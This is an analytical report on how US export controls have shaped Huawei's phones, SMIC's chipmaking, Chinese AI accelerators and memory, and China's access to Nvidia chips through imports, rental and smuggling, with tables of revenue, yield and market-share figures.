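In August 2020 Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, said that its phones had "no chip supply" and that this might be the last generation of high-end Kirin chips. Fortune (2020) reported that Huawei had shipped 240 million phones in 2019. The last TSMC-made model, the Kirin 9000, used a 5-nanometre process, then the most advanced available. PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind* reported a leak that TSMC had delivered only 8.8 million of the 15 million chips Huawei ordered.

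The table shows Huawei's revenue. The totals for 2020 and 2021 come from Capacity Media's *Huawei revenue falls 28.5% in a year as US sanctions continue*, the 2021 consumer figure from Fierce Network's *Huawei revenue drops, profits jump in 2021*, and the 2025 figures from eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025*.

| Year | Total revenue (billion yuan) | Consumer business (billion yuan) |
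|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 891.4 | about 480 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 243.4 |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 344.5 |

Huawei's consumer business, which includes phones, lost half its revenue in a year. Part of the loss came directly from missing chips. Part came from the sale of its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in November 2020, which Huawei sold because it could no longer supply it with parts. Huawei's share of the world phone market fell below 4 per cent, according to figures in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to expand consumer products*, and Apple overtook the Chinese brands in China towards the end of 2021.

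By 2025 Huawei was again the top phone seller in China, and its total revenue was only 1 per cent below the 2020 level, though its consumer revenue was still nearly 30 per cent down. It probably shipped a little over 45 million phones in 2024, according to Fidelity's *After years of survival, China's Huawei returns to revenue peak*. That is less than a fifth of the 2019 figure, which included Honor. Huawei spent a record 192.3 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, or 21.8 per cent of revenue (Huawei 2026). Some of that spending must have gone on replacing things it used to buy, but the company does not publish how much.

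### HarmonyOS

The 2019 listing also kept Google's apps and app store off new Huawei phones, which mattered mostly abroad because Google's services were already unavailable in China. Huawei introduced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019, and by its count more than 220 million of its devices ran it in 2021. The early phone versions reused Android's open-source code and ran Android apps. Huawei took about five years to release a version independent of Android, HarmonyOS 5, which came out in 2024 and could not run Android apps. By the end of 2025 about 36 million devices ran version 5 or 6, according to TechNode's *Huawei highlights AI, HarmonyOS and auto momentum in annual report* (2026), and Huawei's store had more than 350,000 apps and services. Most Huawei users had not yet moved to the independent version.

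### The 2023 phone

In late August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a new Kirin processor. The research firm TechInsights took one apart and found that China's leading foundry, SMIC, had made the chip with a 7-nanometre process. SMIC had no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, because the Dutch government would not let ASML export them to China, so it used ASML's older deep-ultraviolet machines. The wavelength of their light is too long to print the finest lines in one pass, so the factory prints a layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Every pass adds cost and another chance of misalignment, which lowers the yield. TSMC had made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV in 2018, including one for Huawei, so SMIC knew the method could work.

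Huawei went without new high-end Kirin chips for almost three years, from mid-September 2020 to August 2023. It used stockpiled chips and 4G processors that the US government had licensed the American firm Qualcomm to sell it, but it could not sell a new 5G flagship. The new Kirin chip was about five years behind TSMC, a generation behind the chip in Huawei's 2020 phone, and two behind the 3-nanometre processor in the iPhone that Apple launched a few weeks later. Huawei has since secretly obtained some TSMC output for its Ascend AI chips. Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024) reported that TSMC had stopped supplying the intermediary.

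Self-supply is harder to date. SMIC could make the phone chip in 2023, but a consultancy cited in Fidelity's report still considered yields a constraint on Huawei in early 2025, so SMIC was not yet making as many as Huawei needed. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* rates China's progress more highly. It reports that Huawei's Pura 70 phones had 33 Chinese components and only 5 from elsewhere, and it calls export controls "at best a short-term palliative". But a component count gives a minor part the same weight as a processor, and it leaves out the imported machines that made the processor.

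Even so, Huawei supports the strong claim better than TaihuLight does, at least on self-supply. Without the denial, Huawei would almost certainly have kept buying from TSMC, and SMIC would have had no comparable customer for its expensive, low-yield 7-nanometre process. The denial did not create that process, since SMIC had probably started work on it before Huawei lost TSMC, and TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022. But Huawei's orders gave SMIC a reason to expand production.

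SMIC also needed the right machines, and the United States and its allies had let it buy most of them. The Dutch government did not require licences for ASML's better deep-ultraviolet machines until 1 September 2023, three days after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale.

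## China's AI chips since 2022: what it can make

The chip that SMIC made for Huawei's 2023 phone was small, and each phone needed only one. An AI accelerator, a chip for training and running AI models, is several times larger, needs special memory beside it, and is used in groups of hundreds or thousands. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's purchases of accelerators and of much of what it needs to make them, but China still makes them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, but that these will have less than 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's output.

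### How an accelerator is made and what the controls reach

Production starts with the design of the circuits. A foundry such as SMIC or TSMC prints them on silicon wafers and cuts the wafers into individual pieces called dies. Meanwhile, a memory maker stacks dies of ordinary computer memory (DRAM) to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which delivers data fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with very fine wiring. Foundries cannot print a single die much larger than 850 mm², so newer accelerators hold several logic dies. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two logic dies to eight stacks of HBM. Finally, software translates AI programs into instructions for the chip.

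American pressure reached the foundry stage three years before the controls on AI chips.

| Date | Measure | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch government, at US urging, blocks SMIC's purchase of an EUV machine | Fabrication |
| December 2020 | The US puts SMIC on the Entity List and bars tools needed only for 10 nm and below | Fabrication |
| October 2022 | The US restricts AI chips, advanced chipmaking tools and technical help from Americans | Finished chips, fabrication |
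| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict more tools; in October the US tightens its own rules | Finished chips, fabrication |
| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM | Memory |

The October 2022 rules defined a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower links in China. The October 2023 rules restricted those versions too. The latest rule, from November 2026, concerns renting chips abroad and does not affect production.

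These measures don't stop Chinese companies from designing accelerators or writing software for them, but the foreign direct product rule still bars TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. In 2024, Huawei secretly obtained about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through an intermediary.

### What SMIC can print

Chinese firms are least constrained in chip design. *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (Cao, 2026) describes a debate over whether they should build general-purpose graphics processors like Nvidia's or narrower custom chips. Most of them need SMIC to make either kind, because it is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate obstacle than design.

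SMIC still makes chips without EUV machines. According to Epoch AI, its best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia is using for its new Rubin chip, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to raise density by only about 20 per cent, and TSMC to keep its twofold lead until 2030. Chips made with N+3 also use more energy. A teardown of a Huawei phone chip found progress in density but a significant gap in efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

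Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the research firm SemiAnalysis gave what it called a conservative estimate for processes of 7 nanometres and below: 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put the whole country's output at less than 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026, with a goal of 100,000 in one to two years. Output can fall short of capacity, but idle machines are unlikely to explain a difference this large, since SMIC ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026).

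SMIC does not publish its yield. *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026), on the Russian telecoms site MForum.ru, repeats a rumour of 30 per cent for the 7-nanometre process, which is weak evidence. The effect of die size is easier to work out, because faults land on a wafer more or less at random. The yield is roughly e^(−D×A), where A is the die's area and D is the number of faults per unit of area. An Epoch AI example assumes a 70 per cent yield for a 137 mm² phone chip, which implies about 0.0026 faults per square millimetre. The table applies that rate to Huawei's accelerators.

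| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield at the same fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 | 70% (assumed) |
| Ascend 950, each of two logic dies | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, each of two logic dies | about 665 | 18% |
| Near the maximum size | 800 | 12% |

The 910C was Huawei's best accelerator in 2025, and many of its logic dies reportedly came from TSMC. Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950, which depends much more on SMIC. On these assumptions, the smaller dies give about twice as much usable silicon per wafer. Actual yields may be higher than the table's, because manufacturers can often switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

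### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) now limits China's AI chip production more than logic dies do. In the last months of 2024, before the US restrictions took effect, Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei and expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The Chinese replacement comes mainly from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), already the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary DRAM. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss of 5.3 billion a year earlier. But the article, from November, concludes that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume.

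Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported in October that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E met specifications, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader. In early December Hindustan Times reported that CXMT had started producing HBM3, the previous generation, and that a fifth of the output was usable. The two reports probably describe the same product, since one of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3 in tests. South Korean firms began shipping HBM3 in 2022, so CXMT is about four years behind, and further behind in quality.

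Huawei designed its 2026 chips around this shortage. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has 128 GB of a slower memory, probably related to the kind used in phones, which CXMT can make in quantity. It is meant for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic. The 950DT has HBM and more than twice the memory bandwidth (4 terabytes per second instead of 1.6), which matters more for writing the reply. Much of Huawei's 2026 production still depends on foreign memory, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

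| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the stockpile and earlier smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About two-thirds of the chips could use Chinese memory, but only 16 per cent would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative because it inferred them from unexplained revenue jumps at two Samsung distributors.

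### Packaging

The controls restrict packaging least. China has had large packaging companies for decades, because foreign chipmakers outsourced the work to them. According to Epoch AI, the controls also don't cover most of the machines that bond one die to another, including those from the Dutch firm Besi and the Austrian firm EV Group. The controls do cover the machines that deposit the copper for the tiny vertical wires through a stack.

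Huawei is trying to use this opening to get around the limits on printing. Its LogicFolding method splits a circuit across two layers of silicon and bonds them face to face, so the same footprint holds more transistors. Huawei reports that its 2026 phone chip, the first to use the method, has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre of footprint and uses 41 per cent less power. Huawei wants to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

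Accelerators will be harder to stack than phone chips. Both layers have to work, so a 70 per cent yield for a single phone die becomes about 50 per cent for a pair. The same calculation gives about 1 per cent for a pair of 800 mm² dies, before counting bonding failures. Large stacked dies also produce far more heat. Huawei does not plan to use the method in an Ascend until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack logic dies in 2028, on a much finer process.

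### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

Huawei's 950 reaches 2 petaflops on 4-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI models use to save time, compared with 13.5 for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. On 8-bit numbers, the 950 is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, where the 950DT has half as much as the B300 and about as much as the H100. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's and expects that lag to last until at least 2030.

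Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents to add them up. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal about 880,000 H100s, and the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make equal 23 million. These totals imply that each 910C counts for about 0.8 of an H100 and each 950 for about 0.5. Huawei's chips therefore seem to have become slower at raw arithmetic when the company moved to smaller dies that SMIC could make, though the comparison is rough because Epoch AI rates the 910C and the 950 on different number formats.

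Official American figures for Huawei's output have been much lower. According to AI Frontiers, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for that year is 800,000. Part of the difference may be chips that Huawei assembled from TSMC dies it already had.

CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. That is inconsistent with a share of 4 per cent, but it is close to Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's potential output in 2026, using only Chinese HBM, is nearly 200 times less than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's estimate is the better figure for judging self-supply, though it understates Huawei's capacity because it leaves out the 950PR.

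### Many weak chips in one system

Large models run on many chips that constantly exchange data. Nvidia's standard system joins 72 chips in one rack with copper cables, and every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by joining more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, with optical links between the racks. Each chip can send 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 in Nvidia's Blackwell rack. According to UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026), a Huawei chairman, Xu Zhijun, said the company had deployed more than 1,000 systems built on the 910C.

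The next system, due at the end of 2026, joins 8,192 Ascend 950s. At that size Huawei can no longer give every chip a full-speed path to every other. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group, and eight groups in the system, so data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested. This layout is better suited to the many recent models that consist of small "experts", only a few of which handle any given word. Spreading the experts over more chips lightens the load on each chip, and the messages between them are tiny. Huawei has not published measurements of how well the largest system handles heavier traffic.

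Making up for weaker chips by using more of them takes more electricity. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, with higher energy use and more complicated engineering. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of older Ascend chips and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). A server with eight H100s draws at most about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 per chip. Some of Horinger's power goes to networks and storage, which makes the comparison a little unfair to Huawei, but the H100 is also four years old.

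The 950 may need more power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI projects that a new building at Horinger, designed for 950s, will add about 37,000 H100-equivalents and draw 135 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At these rates, all the Ascends that Huawei makes in 2026 would need two to three gigawatts. China adds more generating capacity than that in an ordinary month, so electricity raises Huawei's costs but probably doesn't limit its production.

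### Software and DeepSeek's data

Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, has had far longer to mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which dates from 2018. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

China's position in AI chips improved in 2026. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) reported in August that Huawei had trained a 505-billion-parameter model on its Ascend 910B chips, without Nvidia chips. DeepSeek used Ascends for part of the training of its smaller V4-Flash model. On 30 September, DeepSeek released programming tools for the Ascend 950, developed with Huawei's support, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. One of them,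 the language TileLang, also works on Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek is not committing to Huawei alone.

On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950DT, with data from live traffic. It compared the chip with an unnamed rival. The Ascend figures below come from Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. The rival's come from HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*, which adds that the industry generally takes the rival to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

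| | Ascend 950DT | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token (milliseconds) | 277 | 205 |
| Speed of each reply (tokens per second) | 138 | 239 |
| Revenue per chip per hour at off-peak prices (yuan) | 118 | 318 |

The Ascend 950DT achieves 37 per cent of the GB200's performance, a good result for a chip with such low peak arithmetic speed. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* puts that speed at 17 per cent of the GB200's and its memory bandwidth at 50 per cent. The result falls between the two because writing a reply depends mostly on memory bandwidth. The Ascend was about three times slower at reading prompts.

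DeepSeek's workload hid much of that weakness. Prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, but 97.2 per cent of the input was already stored from earlier requests, so the chips had little new input to process. The data cover only about two hours, and DeepSeek chose the model and tuned the software. A company with shorter conversations or an unmodified model would probably get lower performance from the chip.

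The figures also do not show which chip is cheaper to use, because DeepSeek left out what it pays for chips and electricity. World Journal's *德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%* reports a Deutsche Bank estimate that DeepSeek could earn a gross margin of about 80 per cent using Huawei's Ascend chips. The bank's analyst warned that DeepSeek may pay less for the chips than other buyers, and that training large new models still requires advanced foreign computing power. Huawei's 950DT systems for training are still in testing.

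The controls have probably helped Huawei's software more than any other part of its business. Nvidia improved CUDA by fixing the problems that leading AI companies ran into. If Chinese AI companies could have bought enough Nvidia chips, they would have had little reason to work through similar problems with Huawei's software.

### Chinese chipmaking tools

All these stages depend on chipmaking tools. Before the controls, Chinese companies supplied about 10 to 15 per cent of the tools China bought, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. It puts their share at 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. Goldman Sachs, quoted by World Journal, gives a lower figure of 26 per cent for 2025 and expects 38 per cent by 2028.

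According to the CSIS analysis, the 2025 share beat the government's target of 30 per cent. That is too generous if the target is the one in China's 2015 industrial roadmap, which was 30 per cent of the tools for 20- to 14-nanometre processes, because most of the recent sales have probably been for older processes. Chinese firms now supply about 40 per cent of the Chinese market for etching and thin-film machines, which carve and coat the wafer. China is much further behind in lithography. The roadmap called for it to make advanced deep-ultraviolet machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Former ASML engineers in Shenzhen have reportedly built an EUV machine using parts from older ASML ones, but Epoch AI does not expect Chinese advanced lithography to be ready for production until after 2030.

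### What the controls added

China's push for self-sufficiency is older than any of these controls. A government plan called for it as early as 2006, and the chip fund dates from 2014. The state has put about $150 billion into the effort since 2014, according to CSIS's localization analysis. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in 2021 alone.

CSIS has published two rather different views of what the controls added to this. In one, the late-2024 "True Impact" paper, Gregory Allen denies that there is a simple relationship between controls and the pace of Chinese progress. He points out that China advanced fastest in industries with no controls, such as solar cells, and that Naura is a leading maker of tools for both solar cells and chips. He also found that research spending at China's eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast from 2015, and slightly more slowly after 2021. One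 explanation he offers is that the 2022 rules raised Chinese demand for local tools but also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise.

The localization analysis argues that the main effect of the controls has been to speed up adoption of Chinese equipment. For decades the government had pressed companies to buy Chinese, with disappointing results, because foreign products were better. The controls gave companies their own reason to switch, since they might lose a foreign supplier at any time. Allen's paper also gives good evidence for this. The memory maker YMTC put more than 800 people to work on removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it.

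The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Allen mostly measures what toolmakers spend and can do, while the localization analysis mostly measures what chipmakers buy. Allen's data also end in 2024, a year earlier than the localization data. The controls could have sped up chipmakers' switch to Chinese tools without much affecting toolmakers' spending or abilities. In Allen's data, Chinese firms still had only 9.6 per cent of the domestic market in 2023, so almost all of the rise came in the next two years.

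Some of this rise may only reflect falling purchases of foreign tools. Chinese chipmakers expected tighter controls and stockpiled foreign tools in 2023 and 2024, which held down the Chinese share. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and another Dutch toolmaker, ASM, told investors that they expected these purchases to fall. When purchases of foreign tools fall, the Chinese share rises even if Chinese toolmakers sell no more. The localization analysis also cites a 9.8 per cent fall in China's chip output in 2022 as an effect of the controls, but the October rules were in force for less than three months of that year.

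Even so, it is hard to explain by subsidies alone why the share stayed low through seven years of them and then at least doubled in two. Subsidies take time to work, so some of the increase would have come anyway. The controls probably brought it forward by a few years for tools that were already nearly good enough, such as etching machines. There is no comparable sign that they have sped up Chinese lithography, where the main obstacles were not a lack of money or motivation.

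### Denying chips and denying tools

The United States has restricted sales to China of both AI accelerators and the tools for making them at the same time. The first restriction creates customers for Chinese accelerators, but the second limits how many China can make and how good they are.

CXMT's HBM is the clearest example of export controls creating demand for a Chinese product. It costs more than foreign HBM and performs worse, and most of what CXMT makes is unusable. If Chinese firms could buy from SK Hynix, few would want it. Because they cannot, CXMT has started production anyway, and production is how a manufacturer learns to raise its yield. But CXMT also lacks EUV machines and some other advanced equipment, which slows this learning. CXMT began developing HBM3E in 2024, before the HBM ban, so the ban did not start this work, though CXMT may well have seen it coming.

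SMIC is in a similar position. Chinese chip designers have nowhere else to go, so it can raise its prices, and its profit nearly tripled in a year to $479 million in the second quarter of 2026. But when its factories are almost full, additional customers give it money to expand without increasing its output. Hindustan Times reports that the expansion is slow largely because SMIC has trouble getting advanced tools. AI Frontiers argues that because the tool controls kept SMIC small, Chinese firms still wanted Nvidia's chips in large numbers.

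Denying chips while selling tools would have been the policy most likely to speed up Chinese self-supply, because SMIC would have had both Huawei's orders and EUV machines. This partly happened between 2020 and 2023, when Huawei had lost TSMC but SMIC could still buy good deep-ultraviolet machines. The situation in die bonding is roughly the same today. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Huawei probably chose LogicFolding partly because it could get bonding machines, so the controls have also changed which technologies China works on.

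Selling China chips while denying it chipmaking tools would have left SMIC and CXMT with fewer customers and no better equipment. It would also have given China far more computing power straight away, which the October 2022 rules were meant to prevent.

Epoch AI's projections suggest that the tool controls will matter for longer than the shortage of HBM. It expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as CXMT expands and improves. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's, because SMIC cannot print dense enough chips. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 18 times as many Chinese wafers going into HBM as at the end of 2026, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia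 in 2028.

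## China's AI chips since 2022: who buys them and how much compute China has

A factory that makes expensive, unreliable chips can improve only if somebody keeps buying them. From 2022 to early 2025, most Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy Chinese chips because Nvidia could still sell them weakened versions of its own. Since then, the US government has banned those sales, allowed them again and approved a much better chip, while the Chinese government has pressed its companies not to buy from Nvidia. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad and use smuggled ones, which together supply nearly half of China's compute, the processing capacity it has for training and running AI models.

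### Nvidia's weakened chips

After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia sold the H800 in China, which had slower links between chips than the H100. The October 2023 rules covered the H800 too, so Nvidia replaced it with the H20. The H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but more and faster memory, which made it poor for training models and quite good for running them.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it could no longer use. In July the government promised to grant the licences after all. Former officials and security experts called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, according to Phenomenal World (2025). The journal also reports that as recently as March, no major technology company had dared to suggest giving China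 access to leading American AI hardware.

Nvidia did not regain its Chinese market after the reversal. Within weeks, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip.

President Trump went further in December 2025, saying that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and is more than six times as fast as the H20. The rule, published in January (Federal Register, 2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200's TPP is about 16,000. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200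 shipments to China* (2026), exporters also had to have the chips tested in the United States and pay a 25 per cent tariff, and could send China no more than half the quantity they sold to American customers.

The table shows these chips' progress from application to delivery. The first two figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The committee published the licensing data without going through the agencies that normally keep it secret. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* gives the approvals by buyer.

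| Stage | H200s and similar AMD chips |
|---|---|
| Companies asked to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| US government approved | 879,000 |
| Approved for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD | 272,000 |
| Delivered by May 2026 | none |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |

Deliveries had begun by July, but a Commerce official told the committee that there had been very few (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

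The reported stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with those sales. Together they imply a price of about $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what an H200 costs, so either the stock is smaller than reported or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of it as sold. If exporters had delivered all 879,000 approved chips, China would have gained about as much compute as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output.

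### Whose policy protects Chinese chipmakers

Since mid-2025, Chinese policy has been the main barrier to imports of Nvidia's H20 and then its H200. Hindustan Times reports that Beijing has in effect blocked H200 imports to push companies towards domestic chips. It has let a few through. According to Financial Express, several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 in recent months, a fifteenth of what Washington had approved for Tencent alone. American law is still the barrier to Nvidia's better chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations.

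Chinese companies clearly wanted the H200. Exporters may have inflated their applications, but they are unlikely to have asked to ship 3.4 million chips without serious interest from buyers. Recently, then, Beijing has done at least as much as Washington to remove Nvidia as a competitor.

Beijing might not have blocked Nvidia's chips without the US controls. In 2022 Huawei made few accelerators, and blocking Nvidia's would have crippled China's AI companies. The controls gave Huawei its first large customers and showed every Chinese buyer that American supply could stop overnight. By 2025 Beijing had a domestic chip industry to protect, and it could turn foreign chips away at the border because its companies were renting better ones abroad.

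Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, count the protected home market and production capacity as China's two structural advantages. With enough demand, companies can cut costs and pay for research. But when domestic chips are scarce, keeping out foreign ones leaves China with less computing power. The chips in Hong Kong, if there really are 600,000, have about two-thirds of the total arithmetic speed of Huawei's yearly output. Now that Washington has restricted rental abroad, Beijing's decision on whether to admit these chips will be a good measure of how much computing power it is willing to give up for self-supply.

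### Market shares

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put his company's share of China's AI chip market at 95 per cent around the start of the Biden administration, 50 per cent in May 2025 and zero that October. The last figure reflected what Nvidia could sell at the time. Huang was also arguing for looser controls, so he had a reason to make the loss sound total.

Chinese and international analysts measure whole years. Their figures, which Hindustan Times reports, show a slower change.

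| Year | Huawei (Everbright Securities) | All Chinese chipmakers (UBS) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 10% | not given |
| 2025 | 20% | 40% |
| 2028 | not given | nearly 90% (forecast) |

If the two firms define the market in the same way, other Chinese companies together sold about as much as Huawei in 2025. They include Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. Foreign companies still had 60 per cent of the market, much of it presumably from H20s that Nvidia sold before April.

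Even if the Chinese share reaches the 90 per cent that UBS forecasts, China could still have a severe shortage of chips. As with chipmaking tools, the share can rise just because foreign sales fall. The forecast also does not cover the chips that Chinese companies use outside China.

### Rented and smuggled compute

Remote access means renting computing capacity in a data centre abroad instead of importing the chips. It grew out of a gap in the American controls of October 2023, which restricted sales to overseas companies headquartered in China but let a company from Singapore or Malaysia buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. The AI Diffusion Framework would have narrowed the gap, but the Trump administration dropped the framework, and data centres multiplied in South-East Asia, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

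The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Chinese-made chips and legally imported Nvidia chips make up the remaining 55 per cent or so. The smuggling estimate can't be precise because nobody reports smuggling, but few people now dispute that it is large. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but said Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

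Denial has therefore reduced China's access to advanced chips less than its imports of them. Without export controls, Chinese companies would have bought most of the chips they rented and installed them in China. Renting was less convenient and secure and meant paying a middleman, but they could still train models on Nvidia's best hardware.

### Models that need fewer chips

Chinese companies have also reduced the compute they need. The best-known case is DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024. DeepSeek says it trained the model in under two months on 2,048 H800s for about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

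Several methods made this possible. The model has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but it is divided into "experts" and uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which roughly doubles a chip's speed. It also set aside some of each chip's processors to manage data traffic, which helped make up for the H800's slow links.

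That last method was a direct response to denial. The others would have helped on any chip, and American companies were working on similar ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that he would have preferred no ban.

Chip controls can still matter when AI models become more efficient, because efficiency multiplies whatever compute a company has. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (February 2025) identifies DeepSeek's success as the main evidence cited by people who think efficient models make the controls pointless. But DeepSeek published its methods, so a rival with six times as many chips could use them to train larger models or run six times as many experiments. A lab with fewer chips than its rivals can't keep up through efficiency alone unless its discoveries are better or stay secret.

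Some of the apparent efficiency also came from other companies' compute through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's design. Z.AI's next flagship model, with about 3 trillion parameters, is late partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, according to one of the newspaper's sources.

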